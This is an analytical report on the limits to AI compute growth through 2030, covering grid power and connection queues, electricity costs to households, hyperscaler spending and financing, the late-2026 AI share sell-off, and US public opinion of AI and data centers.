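Capacity, in gigawatts (GW), is the most power a site can draw at one moment. Energy, in terawatt-hours (TWh), is what it uses over a period. Forecasts of the two are easy to confuse. One gigawatt running without pause for a year uses 8.76 TWh. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study for the US Department of Energy, forecasts that US data centers will use 649 TWh in 2030, an average draw of 74 GW. Data centers use only about half of the grid capacity they reserve, because they need backup and time for maintenance, so the forecast implies 148 GW of grid connections.

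### Forecasts to 2030

Forecasters start from different evidence. Smith and colleagues add up expected purchases of servers and chips and do not model a power shortage. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, allows for shortages of chips and electrical equipment. Epoch AI and EPRI, the US utilities' research institute, extrapolated from chip production and spending in 2025. The highest figure comes from the research organization RAND, as cited in the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

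| Forecast | What it covers | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| IEA | Energy, all data centers worldwide | 950 TWh, up from 485 TWh in 2025 |
| Smith and colleagues | Energy, all US data centers | 649 TWh (range 521 to 843), up from 192 TWh in 2024 |
| Epoch AI and EPRI | Capacity, AI only | Over 100 GW worldwide, over 50 GW in the US |
| Ostrovsky | Capacity, AI only, US | 100 GW if the trend continues |
| RAND, cited by the ITU | Capacity, AI only, worldwide | Up to 327 GW |

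Smith and colleagues forecast that data centers will use 11.8% of US electricity in 2030, up from 4.7% in 2024, and account for a third of the growth in US demand. The largest uncertainty they tested is how heavily the chips are used. They assume that servers answering users run at 20% of their maximum on average. If those servers ran at 30% and idle servers also drew more power than assumed, the forecast would rise by a fifth. The number of chips is also uncertain. In early 2025 the IEA expected US data centers to use only about 430 TWh in 2030, and Smith and colleagues attribute the difference from their own forecast to different assumptions about chip shipments.

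These forecasts imply rates of compute growth. If chips keep becoming 40% more efficient each year, compute's annual growth factor is 1.4 times that of power. The table starts from 30 GW at the end of 2025.

| Growth of compute per year | Growth of power per year | AI power worldwide, end of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold (the historical pace) | 2.4-fold | 390 GW | 2,200 GW |
| 2.5-fold (chip sales since 2024) | 1.8-fold | 170 GW | 540 GW |
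| 2-fold | 1.4-fold | 87 GW | 180 GW |
| 1.7-fold (no more wafers to take from other industries) | 1.2-fold | 54 GW | 79 GW |

At the historical pace, AI would need about twice the generating capacity of the United States by the end of 2030. No forecaster expects that, and even the 327 GW that RAND forecasts would support only 2.3-fold growth in compute.

The IEA expects the electricity use of AI-focused data centers to triple between 2025 and 2030. That would support compute growth of about 1.7-fold a year, and at the historical ratio, compute and time horizons would both double every 15 months. Tripling in five years requires electricity use to grow by about 25% a year, half the 50% growth in 2025. The IEA says tightening bottlenecks have made faster growth less likely, but it sees room for higher demand after 2030, once manufacturers have expanded.

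The years to 2028 matter most for whether AI progress continues at its recent pace. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year until then and the United States keeps its share, US sites will need about 100 GW more than at the end of 2025, an increase of 34 GW a year. Smith and colleagues expect all US data centers to add 17.4 GW of grid connections a year.

### Waiting for the grid

Before a large data center can draw power from the grid, the grid operator has to check that the lines and substations can carry it. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) explains the procedure. The operator first simulates the grid at peak demand with the new site added and estimates the cost of any upgrades. If the developer accepts the cost, the operator works out how to physically connect the site and quotes a price for that too. The two sides then sign an agreement, and the utility starts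 building the upgrades.

New power plants also need permission to connect to the grid. The median plant that connected in 2023 had waited 55 months, compared with less than 20 months in 2005. A region can therefore be short of power while plants that could supply it are waiting to connect.

Operators handle requests in order of arrival and charge little for them, so developers submit requests for many projects they may never build. Some ask to connect the same project in several places. Developers have withdrawn 72% of all requests made since 2000. Each withdrawal can force the operator to repeat its studies of later projects, because it had assumed that the withdrawn project would pay for certain upgrades. In one extreme case, a repeat study raised a wind farm's share of the costs from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm was running.

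As of October 2025, data centers had asked to connect 143.5 GW of load to the main Texas grid, whose record demand is 85.9 GW. If developers withdrew 72% of those requests, about 40 GW would remain, nearly half the record.

Developers with a place in the queue also need equipment. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) puts the wait for gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines at two to six years, which is often longer than it takes to build the data centre.

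Some grid operators have made the queue faster by studying projects in groups, so that one withdrawal disrupts the others less, and by asking for larger deposits. Texas goes further and lets power plants connect before the utility has finished the upgrades, if the plants agree to switch off whenever the lines are full. Works in Progress credits this policy for much of the state's speed in connecting plants. Between December 2020 and September 2025, peak solar output in Texas rose from 4 to 29.8 GW. The other large US grids offer the same option, but developers of 87% of the capacity in their queues choose to wait for a full connection, because only fully connected plants can earn payments for being available at peak times.

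### Generating power on site

A developer can avoid the wait by building its own power plant. xAI's first Memphis data center could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts (MW) from the grid when it opened in 2024, so the company installed 422 MW of gas turbines. It planned to keep them as a backup after the utility upgraded the connection. The turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls, and levels of nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, rose sharply in nearby neighborhoods.

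Works in Progress reports that 62% of data centers are considering off-grid power. But the IEA's satellite tracking found that only about a fifth of US projects with on-site gas had started clearing land or building. The IEA expects on-site gas to supply 15 to 27 GW of data center demand by 2030, mostly in the United States.

A data center without a grid connection needs spare generators to cover breakdowns, maintenance and sudden changes in load. On a grid, hundreds of other plants can cover the failure of one turbine. The IEA estimates that a developer has to build 30 to 70% more generating capacity than the site needs, so the 15 to 27 GW would take between 20 and 46 GW of generating equipment.

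Equipment for on-site gas power is hard to get. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, and the IEA doubts that on-site gas is necessarily faster for data centers at large scale.

Turbine makers could build more factories, but their history makes them cautious. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* recounts that they expanded in the early 2000s for a boom in electricity demand that then collapsed, and the unused capacity nearly bankrupted them. A factory takes decades to pay off, so a few years of high prices may not persuade them to build more.

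Solar panels and batteries are easier to obtain, but most batteries run down after a few hours, too soon to get a data center through several cloudy days. Batteries can also smooth the load in AI data centers, where demand can swing by more than half of the site's capacity within a second as thousands of chips start and stop together. The IEA expects data centers to have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030, partly for this purpose. Nuclear plants suit a constant load, but new ones take too long to build to add much before 2030. Columbia Business School lists small modular reactors, a compact design meant for factory production, among the on-site options developers are turning to.

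### Using less at peak hours

Grids have spare capacity for most of the year, because utilities build them for the few hours when demand is highest. In Texas, 42% of capacity went unused for half of 2024. A data center that agrees to cut its use in peak hours can connect without adding to peak demand, so in principle the utility doesn't need new plants to serve it.

Ostrovsky reports an estimate that data centers could free 76 GW of existing US capacity by cutting their yearly consumption by 0.25%. That is equivalent to shutting down for 22 hours a year, or running at half power for 44 hours. A developer would lose 0.25% of its compute, far less than it would lose by waiting a year for a grid connection.

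The 76 GW is a national total, though, and spare generation doesn't help a site whose local power line is full. Cutting power is also harder for training than for answering users' requests. A large training run uses many thousands of chips in step, so a cut means pausing or shrinking the whole run, while users' requests can move to another region. According to eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid*, the US energy secretary's advisory board found that moving requests would barely affect users when a slight delay doesn't matter, but that data centers would still need new power plants.

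The cuts also have to be predictable. When many data centers disconnect at once without warning, the surplus power can destabilize the grid. Utility Dive's *Trendline on Reliability* reports that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, issued a Level 3 alert about such disconnections and ordered action to address them.

Grid operators may soon require data centers to use less grid power at times, instead of leaving the choice to developers. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM board proposes backstop capacity auction, data center curtailment plans* that the board of PJM, which runs the largest US grid, proposed plans in July 2026 for cutting data centers' power. In an emergency, operators can already ask the Department of Energy for authority to make large customers switch to their backup generators, according to Skinner (2026)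 in *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter*.

### The dispute over power as a bottleneck

Grid operators and many AI executives expect a lack of power to hold back AI before 2030. The Texas grid operator forecasts that it won't have enough electricity to meet demand in the summer of 2028. In 2025 the grid operator PJM could not buy enough future capacity for its projected demand, and in July 2026 its shortfall grew even though the price reached the maximum allowed (Howland 2026, *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*). Axios' *Future of Energy* shows a sizable gap in PJM's supply through the end of the decade. NERC's president has spoken of a "five-alarm fire" for reliability. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the think tank CSIS, also describes a severe near-term shortage.

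Ho, Edelman, You and Denain of Epoch AI argued the opposite in December 2025, in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* Their main argument, which Ostrovsky repeats, is that electricity costs little compared with chips, so a company willing to pay for the chips will also pay whatever it takes to power them, even if that means using faster but more expensive sources.

Electricity costs little compared with what a data center's chips can earn. A site with 1 GW of servers might draw 1.4 GW in total. Running at full power all year, it would spend about $2 billion on electricity at 16 cents per kilowatt-hour, the average US household price. The site would cost about $44 billion to build and equip. At Abilene's ratio of chips to power and the open-market rental price of about $5.50 per chip per hour, its chips would rent for about $23 billion a year. A developer could therefore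 pay three times the household price for electricity and still gain by opening a year earlier, provided that the rent also covered the cost of the hardware.

That reasoning works better for one developer than for all of them together. A rich company can outbid others for a turbine, but the total number of turbines doesn't rise until manufacturers expand. The same is true of transformers and places in the queue. Supply isn't fixed, because high prices draw in other sources, such as batteries, smaller engines and old plants that would otherwise have closed. The main disagreement is over how quickly supply grows, which depends more on factories and permits than on cost.

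Evidence from 2026 mostly shows power shortages delaying particular sites without stopping overall growth. The capacity of the most advanced AI data centers, which the IEA calls "AI factories", more than tripled in 18 months. That is at least 2.1-fold a year, enough for compute at those sites to grow 2.9-fold. The capacity of the largest single site has also kept doubling about every ten months. Chip suppliers still could not meet demand from customers whose power supply TSMC had checked. However, a gas shortage has delayed Project Jupiter, the Stargate site in New Mexico.

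Warnings about the grid also became less alarming during the year. NERC found no high-risk regions for the summer of 2026, though analysts called this a reprieve (Larson, 2026, *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn't Settled the Capacity Question*). For the winter, NERC reported better supply, even though it expected demand to rise in 21 of 23 regions. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) was less reassuring. It found more generation than a year earlier but a smaller margin for error, because data centers had added so much demand (The Times Leader, 2026, *Federal regulator warns electric grid at risk in winter cold*). New York's grid operator doesn't expect a statewide shortage until 2033, and expects it to be only 225 MW at first (Walton, 2026, *New York state is short electric resources beginning 2033*).

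A lack of shortages on the grid is weak evidence that AI has enough power, because data centers that can't connect don't count toward demand. Long connection queues therefore make the grid look less strained. NERC has said that delayed connections complicate its forecasts. Grid operators' warnings can also overstate the risk of shortages, since they count proposed data centers that nobody will build.

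Chip sales will probably limit compute growth more than power does until about 2028. US sites would need an extra 100 GW by then. Flexible demand might free 76 GW, and the IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas by 2030, which together come close to that total. But developers would have to use nearly all of the flexible capacity, which other new customers also want, and have the gas plants running two years earlier than the IEA expects. If they got only half of the extra power, US AI power would grow about 1.5-fold a year instead of 1.8-fold, and compute would grow about 2.1-fold. At the historical ratio, time horizons would then double every 11 months, compared with nine months if chips were the only limit. After 2028, the gap between the power needed and the power available widens quickly, because each year of 2.5-fold growth in compute requires almost as much new power as all the previous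 years together.

### The war in Iran, the Gulf and China

The war in Iran disrupted gas supplies and raised the cost of generating electricity in many regions. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) still forecast that world electricity demand would grow by 3.6% in 2026, faster than in 2025. The IEA also expected the largest technology companies to raise their capital spending by 75% that year, from over $400 billion. These forecasts are consistent with the claim that AI companies can absorb higher energy prices. In the calculation above, even a 50% rise in the price of electricity adds only $1 billion a year to the cost of a site whose chips rent for $23 billion.

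The Gulf states' plentiful gas and investment money made them attractive places for AI data centers, but the war has made building there riskier. The IEA notes that combatants have targeted data centers in conflict zones. In April Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, the route for much of the Gulf's oil and gas, probably wouldn't derail the growth of compute. It said a crisis could still slow construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. If that investment were disrupted, developers elsewhere would lose some funding, even if their own electricity stayed cheap.

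China connected 429 GW of new generating capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States, according to the analyst Caroline Wang in the Delaware Valley Journal. Wind and solar made up 83% of that, and they supply less than their rated capacity because they depend on the weather. But China also added 54 GW of coal and gas plants, nearly twice what all the world's AI chips needed at the end of 2025. The government also steers data centers inland, away from crowded city grids, under a policy called Eastern Data, Western Computing.

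AI in China is limited by a shortage of advanced chips rather than electricity, so China can't yet turn its advantage in power into compute. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had only 7% of the computing capacity of xAI's Colossus 2. If China makes or imports more chips, its surplus power would let it install them faster than the United States could. That surplus would help American developers only if they could build in China.

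### Who pays for the new power

Data centers can raise household bills even when they pay for all the electricity they use. One way is through capacity auctions, in which a grid operator pays power plants to be available at peak demand in a future year. All the plants in an area get the same price, set by the most expensive one the operator needs. Suppose a region needs 100 GW and the price is $50,000 per megawatt, for a total of $5 billion. If data centers push the need to 105 GW and the price to $100,000, the total becomes $10.5 billion. The data centers pay $0.5 billion of it, and everyone else pays $10 billion, twice as much as before.

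The cost of the capacity auction in PJM's area, where 67 million people live, rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in 2025. Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, attributes $6.3 billion of the latest auction's cost to data centers, and nearly half of the $63.6 billion total for the last four auctions (Howland (2026), in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). Part of that money pays for capacity to serve data centers that don't exist yet, because PJM buys capacity for the demand it forecasts. In November 2026 the monitor and state consumer advocates asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it removed data centers from the forecast (Howland (2026), in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut from forecast*).

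The slow connection queue makes the auctions more expensive. Works in Progress reports that the $14.7 billion auction would have cost 63% less if PJM had connected 30% of the renewable projects that had been waiting for years.

SemiAnalysis puts more of the blame on PJM. In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Ontiveros (2026) say that power bills in the area have risen by about 20%, mainly because of how PJM designs its auction and models supply and demand. They rebuilt PJM's main model and estimated that errors in it will have cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027, or about $180 each. SemiAnalysis sells energy data to companies with an interest in the question, but its explanation is compatible with the monitor's. A badly designed auction can turn a modest rise in demand into a very large rise in price, and demand would have risen less without the data centers.

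Households can also pay for data centers through grid costs, because utilities spread the cost of lines and substations over all their customers. If a utility builds a substation for a data center that opens late, uses half the power requested or is never built, other customers may have to cover the difference. The IEA warns that this is a particular risk with data centers, which often reserve more capacity than they need at first and increase their use gradually.

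A new customer can also lower other customers' bills by sharing the fixed costs of a grid with spare capacity. This seems to have been the usual effect until recently. A 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that US states where demand grew tended to have lower average retail prices. Between 2020 and 2025, prices often rose less than the national average in Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, where data centers use an especially large share of the power. This doesn't prove that data centers kept prices down, since developers also choose places where power is cheap.

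More recent figures suggest that data centers are raising electricity prices, at least where supply is tight. In the first quarter of 2026, wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest were 76% higher than a year earlier, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centers. That share would be up to 19 percentage points. The percentage effect on household bills would be smaller, because they also cover the cost of the grid. Prices rose much less in Texas, which also has many data centers but relies less on demand forecasts to set prices.

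Special tariffs for large customers are meant to keep these costs off other people's bills. A tariff can make a data center pay for the upgrades it needs and for all the capacity it reserves, even if some goes unused. The data center then bears the loss if it opens late, and has less reason to reserve power it may not need. Some groups that favor rapid construction also support this principle. The America First Policy Institute's *Powering America's Future with Affordable, Reliable Electricity* argues that data centers should "build, bring, or buy" their own power and pay for the infrastructure that serves them.

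A tariff for lines and substations has little effect on the capacity auction price, because that price applies across the whole region. PJM has therefore proposed a separate "backstop" auction to pay for new capacity. It filed the plan with FERC in the summer of 2026 and expects that data center demand could grow by 70 GW by 2038 (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). But PJM can't decide how utilities divide the cost among their customers, and it says the plan will succeed only if the states protect households from paying for it.

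## Whether investors will keep paying

Even if companies never raised their spending on AI chips, they could buy more compute every year, because chips keep giving more computing per dollar. Any faster growth has to come from bigger budgets:

growth of compute = growth of spending × growth of compute per dollar

The amount of computing a dollar buys has historically grown by an estimated 37% a year. At that rate, compute can grow 3.3-fold a year only if spending grows about 2.4-fold a year (3.3 / 1.37).

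Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the improvement in performance per dollar since 2023 higher, at 49% a year after inflation. Companies report spending without adjusting for inflation. On that basis the improvement is 45% a year, so budgets would have to grow about 2.3-fold a year. Epoch AI also found that the improvement varies from year to year. Chips bought in 2024 gave 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, while the gain for 2025 was 91%.

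### How fast budgets are growing

Capital spending, the money companies put into lasting assets such as servers and buildings, has grown quickly but not that quickly. Combined spending by Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle has risen by 70% a year since GPT-4's release in 2023, to nearly $500 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*. The four companies other than Oracle spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's (2026) *Follow the CAPEX*. They expect to spend $720 to $740 billion in the full year.

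The companies have not given figures for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies' spending will probably reach a trillion dollars, which would be growth of 37%. *The macro implications of the AI investment boom* (Slok, van Steenis and colleagues, 2026) collects analysts' forecasts for the five companies, which show spending growing 27%, from $892 billion to $1,131 billion. *AI基建烧钱潮踩刹车了吗 资本开支预测下调40%* (中华网, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's analysts, who also count smaller cloud companies, expect growth of about 40% in 2027 but only a high single-digit percentage in 2028. Apollo's *Peak Growth in AI Capex May Be Behind Us* gives a consensus forecast of about $1 trillion in 2026 and $2 trillion in 2030, or growth of 19% a year.

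The table converts these rates into growth in the compute sold each year, assuming 45% more computing per dollar. The last column also assumes that time horizons keep their historical ratio to compute.

| Growth of spending per year | Basis | Growth of compute sold | Doubling time of the time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3-fold | Needed for the historical pace | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| 1.8-fold | Four largest buyers, third quarter of 2026 | 2.6-fold | 9 months |
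| 1.4-fold | Bloomberg's forecast for 2027 | 2.0-fold | 12 months |
| 1.19-fold | Consensus for 2026 to 2030 | 1.7-fold | 15 months |
| 1.08-fold | Bloomberg's forecast for 2028 | 1.6-fold | 18 months |
| No growth | Flat budgets | 1.45-fold | 22 months |

Growth in the stock of working chips and in the leading developers' compute would slow later than growth in sales. Analysts have also been much too cautious so far. In September 2025 they expected the five companies to spend $495 billion in 2027, less than half of what they expected a year later.

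But no plausible budget can sustain the historical pace. If the four largest buyers raised their spending 2.3-fold every year from $730 billion in 2026, they would spend about $20 trillion in 2030, roughly two thirds of the US economy's yearly output. Even with 70% yearly growth, they would spend $6 trillion. Slok and colleagues estimate that the AI build-out will average 1.9% of US output between 2022 and 2029, compared with 2.3% for the railroads after the Civil War and 1.1% for the telecom boom of the late 1990s.

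### What a gigawatt costs and earns

Computing hardware accounts for about $30 billion of the $44 billion cost of a gigawatt of data center capacity. Nvidia's chief executive puts the total as high as $50 billion, according to The Information. Google spent a similar share on hardware in the third quarter of 2026, when 65% of its spending went to servers and network equipment. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, Investing.com's summary of an analysis by the research firm Bernstein, attributes close to a third of the cost to mechanical and electrical systems. Generators and turbines take about 6%, transformers 5%, and cooling and backup power 4% each.

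Epoch AI spreads these costs over the life of the equipment, adds the return that investors require, and arrives at about $8.5 billion a year for a 1 GW site, including running costs. This figure depends heavily on how long the chips stay useful. It falls to $7 billion if they last seven years and rises to $13 billion if they last three. Google writes its servers off over six years, but with computing per dollar growing 45% a year, new chips will do three times as much for the same money after three years.

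By contrast, the site's chips would earn about $23 billion a year at open-market rents. Rents could fall by 60% before the owner failed to cover costs, or by about 40% if the chips lasted only three years. The owner's return looks safe as long as the customers can pay, but many of them are AI developers that spend more than they earn.

### Who finances it

Until recently the largest buyers paid mostly out of their own cash flow. Epoch AI found that the five companies' operating cash flow was growing by 23% a year and their capital spending by 70%, and projected that spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. On that trend, Alphabet's spending would exceed its cash flow in early 2027 and Meta's would later that year. In fact Alphabet, Amazon and Meta all spent more than their operations brought in during the third quarter of 2026, though a European fine and a stock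 of TPUs for sale accounted for some of Alphabet's $9.1 billion shortfall. Over twelve months the four largest buyers still had $62 billion left after capital spending, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

They have made up the difference by borrowing and selling shares. The Decoder reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon sold bonds. By October, the large cloud companies had sold $48 billion of bonds in European currencies that year, more than triple the total for 2025, according to Apollo's *Europe Is Financing the US AI Buildout*. All five companies remain profitable because accounts spread the cost of a server over its life. However, Apollo's *Hyperscaler Credit Rests on One Consensus Assumption* points out that the case for lending to them assumes their operating cash flow will rise from $600 billion to $2 trillion.

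AI developers have much less cash and rely on their suppliers' credit. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how this works for Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion build-out in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. A company set up for the purpose borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, and Anthropic's lease payments repay them. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, can take over the lease or have the racks sold. Broadcom then covers most of any remaining loss, up to $29 billion.

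Broadcom's guarantee applies to $30 billion of the debt. Lenders provided the other $4.5 billion without it, at 8.5% interest instead of the 5.75% on most of the guaranteed part. The rate is higher partly because these lenders are also repaid last. The buildings are financed in a similar way. Five project companies have borrowed $15.2 billion to build 1.43 GW of capacity, which the cloud company Fluidstack will rent for Anthropic's use, and Google has promised to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack doesn't pay.

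Broadcom and its financial partners want to extend the scheme to more than 20 GW by 2028. If Broadcom guaranteed the same proportion, its maximum exposure would be about $500 billion, roughly 25 times its 2025 revenue from AI semiconductors, although the exposure would shrink as developers paid off their leases. So either lenders will have to accept much more of the risk, or more suppliers will have to share it.

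Leases also let the largest companies add capacity without paying for it upfront. Meta owns a fifth of two data center projects, in Louisiana and Texas, that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029. At the end of September 2026, Google had committed to $924 billion in future purchases and another $152 billion, mainly in leases that had not yet begun. The total is more than five times its capital spending for the year. Commitments this large make a sudden stop less likely, though they would also make it more expensive.

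Anthropic has also turned to the stock market, filing to go public in October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas* (2026). ITWeb's *Anthropic's $2tn IPO bet divides analysts* refers to a valuation of $2 trillion. At that valuation, selling 5% of the company would raise $100 billion, enough for a little over 2 GW. How much Anthropic can raise depends on share prices, which fell sharply that autumn.

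### The fall in AI shares

The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, reached a record on 6 October 2026. On 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, it fell 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below the record. The S&P 500 lost 4.4% that day, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. During the day Nvidia was down 9% and its rival AMD 15%, while Amazon and Alphabet lost 2 to 3%. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026), an index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. The Nasdaq had not recovered by 4 December, when it stood at 24,187.

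Tech stocks fell as investors feared that the Democrats' victory in the US midterms would slow data center construction. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (Reuters, 2026) cites a UBS estimate that pauses in construction could put around 30% of the US capacity due in 2028 at risk. But the election can't explain the whole fall, because chip shares were down 20% before it. Analysts quoted in *AI rout brewing before Democrats won US mid-terms* (Mawson, 2026) also pointed to borrowing costs, how quickly chips lose value, negative free cash flow and doubts about returns.

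The damage was worst among "neoclouds", smaller companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that borrow heavily to buy chips and rent them out. Both companies' shares had lost at least half their value since 6 October, and the price of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record. US interest rates had risen in late summer, but higher rates alone would not ruin a data center. Two extra percentage points on the full $44 billion add $0.9 billion, or about a tenth, to the yearly cost of a gigawatt. However, lenders may refuse to lend at all if they doubt that the tenants will pay.

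In December Bloomberg's analysts cut their forecast for the neoclouds' capital spending between 2027 and 2030 by about 40%, from $1.27 trillion to $755 billion. At $44 billion per gigawatt, the difference would have paid for about 12 GW of capacity. The analysts lowered their forecasts much less for companies that can fund themselves, by 11% for Microsoft and 2% for Amazon.

### Whether any buyer had cut its plans

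These were changes to analysts' forecasts, and 中华网 stresses that the companies themselves had not reduced their spending. By early December, none of the four largest buyers had announced a cut because of weak demand or a lack of money. Microsoft lowered its 2026 plan from $175 billion to $170 billion in October, but it blamed late deliveries of capacity from other companies. Microsoft was also supervising some projects by Nebius, IREN and Nscale more closely, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Reuters. Meta raised the bottom of its spending range by $5 billion, and Amazon and Google left theirs unchanged.

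All of that guidance dates from late October, before the worst of the fall in share prices. But Thoelcke (2026) reports in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* that the chip shortage had not eased in November, when companies renting out chips said customers were lined up for years.

### Whether revenue can carry the build-out

Developers have to buy compute before they know how many customers they will have. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes the risk that they buy too much, which cuts into their margins, or too little, which sends customers to a rival. Bigger projects may also take longer to build, so investors could have to wait longer to find out whether a purchase paid off.

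The best evidence that revenue will keep up comes from Anthropic. Its annualized revenue (the latest month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year) rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026. That is fivefold in five months, while its spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute, because investors lent nearly $50 billion for the build-out, much of it before that jump in revenue. Amazon's chief executive made a similar case for its cloud business, telling investors that cloud revenue could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and that "we can fund this plan". But Amazon's capital spending was growing by 118% a year at the time, so the plan still depends on spending growth slowing or revenue growth speeding up.

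OpenAI's position is weaker. Its annualized revenue passed $25 billion by February 2026, half of the roughly $50 billion it had committed to spend on compute that year. 中华网 reports that its revenue has since fallen short of its target. Its July plan for spending on compute and infrastructure through 2030 would require an average of about $170 billion a year over five years.

SemiAnalysis made the most detailed case against in December. As 金融界's *SemiAnalysis大幅下调2028年AI算力需求预测* (2026) reports, it estimates that AI developers added $35 billion of annualized revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and $33 billion in the third, and will add only $20 to $25 billion in the fourth. SemiAnalysis thinks that the market for AI coding tools is filling up. Customers use more tokens, but prices are falling so fast that the extra use brings in less new money, and better models no longer reliably earn more.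 Earlier in the year SemiAnalysis had documented the shortage of chips for rent, so it isn't a habitual skeptic. Its argument also fits evidence from outside the AI companies. Apollo's *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector* finds no financial gain from AI yet among other American companies, and Apollo's *Slowing Token Spend Shows Compute Demand Isn’t Unlimited* describes slower growth in what customers spend on tokens. (Funds managed by Apollo led the lending for Anthropic's chips, so the firm has no obvious reason to exaggerate the risk.)

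According to SemiAnalysis, AI developers' revenue is still growing, but by a smaller amount each quarter. To support exponential growth in compute, those amounts would have to get larger. SemiAnalysis now expects 38 GW of new AI capacity outside China in 2028, down from 50.5 GW, with OpenAI accounting for 6 GW of the reduction. At $8.5 billion per gigawatt, even the lower figure adds about $320 billion to yearly costs. If AI developers used half of that capacity, they would need about $160 billion of new revenue a year to pay for it. At the rate SemiAnalysis expects for the last quarter of 2026, they would add $80 to $100 billion.

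The two cases conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different years. Contracts and loans already signed will pay for much of what opens in 2027, but most of the revenue needed to justify the 2028 purchases doesn't exist yet. One or two strong quarters could prove the SemiAnalysis forecast wrong, since Anthropic alone added $38 billion of annualized revenue in five months. If the forecast is right, spending on AI chips and related hardware will fall from $726 billion in 2027 to $590 billion in 2028. With 45% more computing per dollar, the smaller sum would still buy about 18% more compute than in 2027. The total stock of AI compute would grow about 1.7-fold in 2028, and at the historical ratio of horizon growth to compute growth, the time horizon would double every 16 months.

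## How the public sees AI and data centers

AI shares fell in November 2026 partly because investors feared that voters' dislike of data centers would slow construction. Polls measure three attitudes: people's general opinion of AI, whether they think it is developing too fast, and whether they would accept a data center near their home. Americans' general opinion of AI has been negative but fairly stable since 2023. Their opposition to nearby data centers grew sharply in 2026. This opposition matters more for compute growth because it can stop data centers from being built.

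### AI in general

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* reports that 37% were more concerned in 2021 and 38% in 2022. The share rose to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI widely known, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. In June 2026, 52% of the 3,488 adults surveyed were more concerned and 9% were more excited. Nearly all of the increase came between 2022 and 2023, although AI has improved enormously since then.

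In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared Pew's survey with four others that also used random samples. All five found more negative views than positive ones, but the size of the gap depended on the question. Pew offered a middle answer, which 37% chose, and its concerned respondents outnumbered the excited ones by nearly six to one. Quinnipiac University asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives, and 55% said harm and 34% said good, a ratio of 1.6 to one.

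Semafor reports that nearly four in ten adults now think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025, in the yearly survey by Gallup and Bentley University. Among adults under 30, nearly half think so. Attitudes had been improving for two years before this rise, according to Gallup.

Many people also worry about extreme outcomes. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 38% of US adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Roser takes the combined 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That is a fair reading, but the question was only about a possibility, and "somewhat concerned" is a mild answer. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

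Liberals and conservatives used to be about equally likely to worry about AI ending humanity. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives told YouGov they were concerned about this. By 2026, the figure had risen to 61% for liberals and was 44% for conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

### The speed of development

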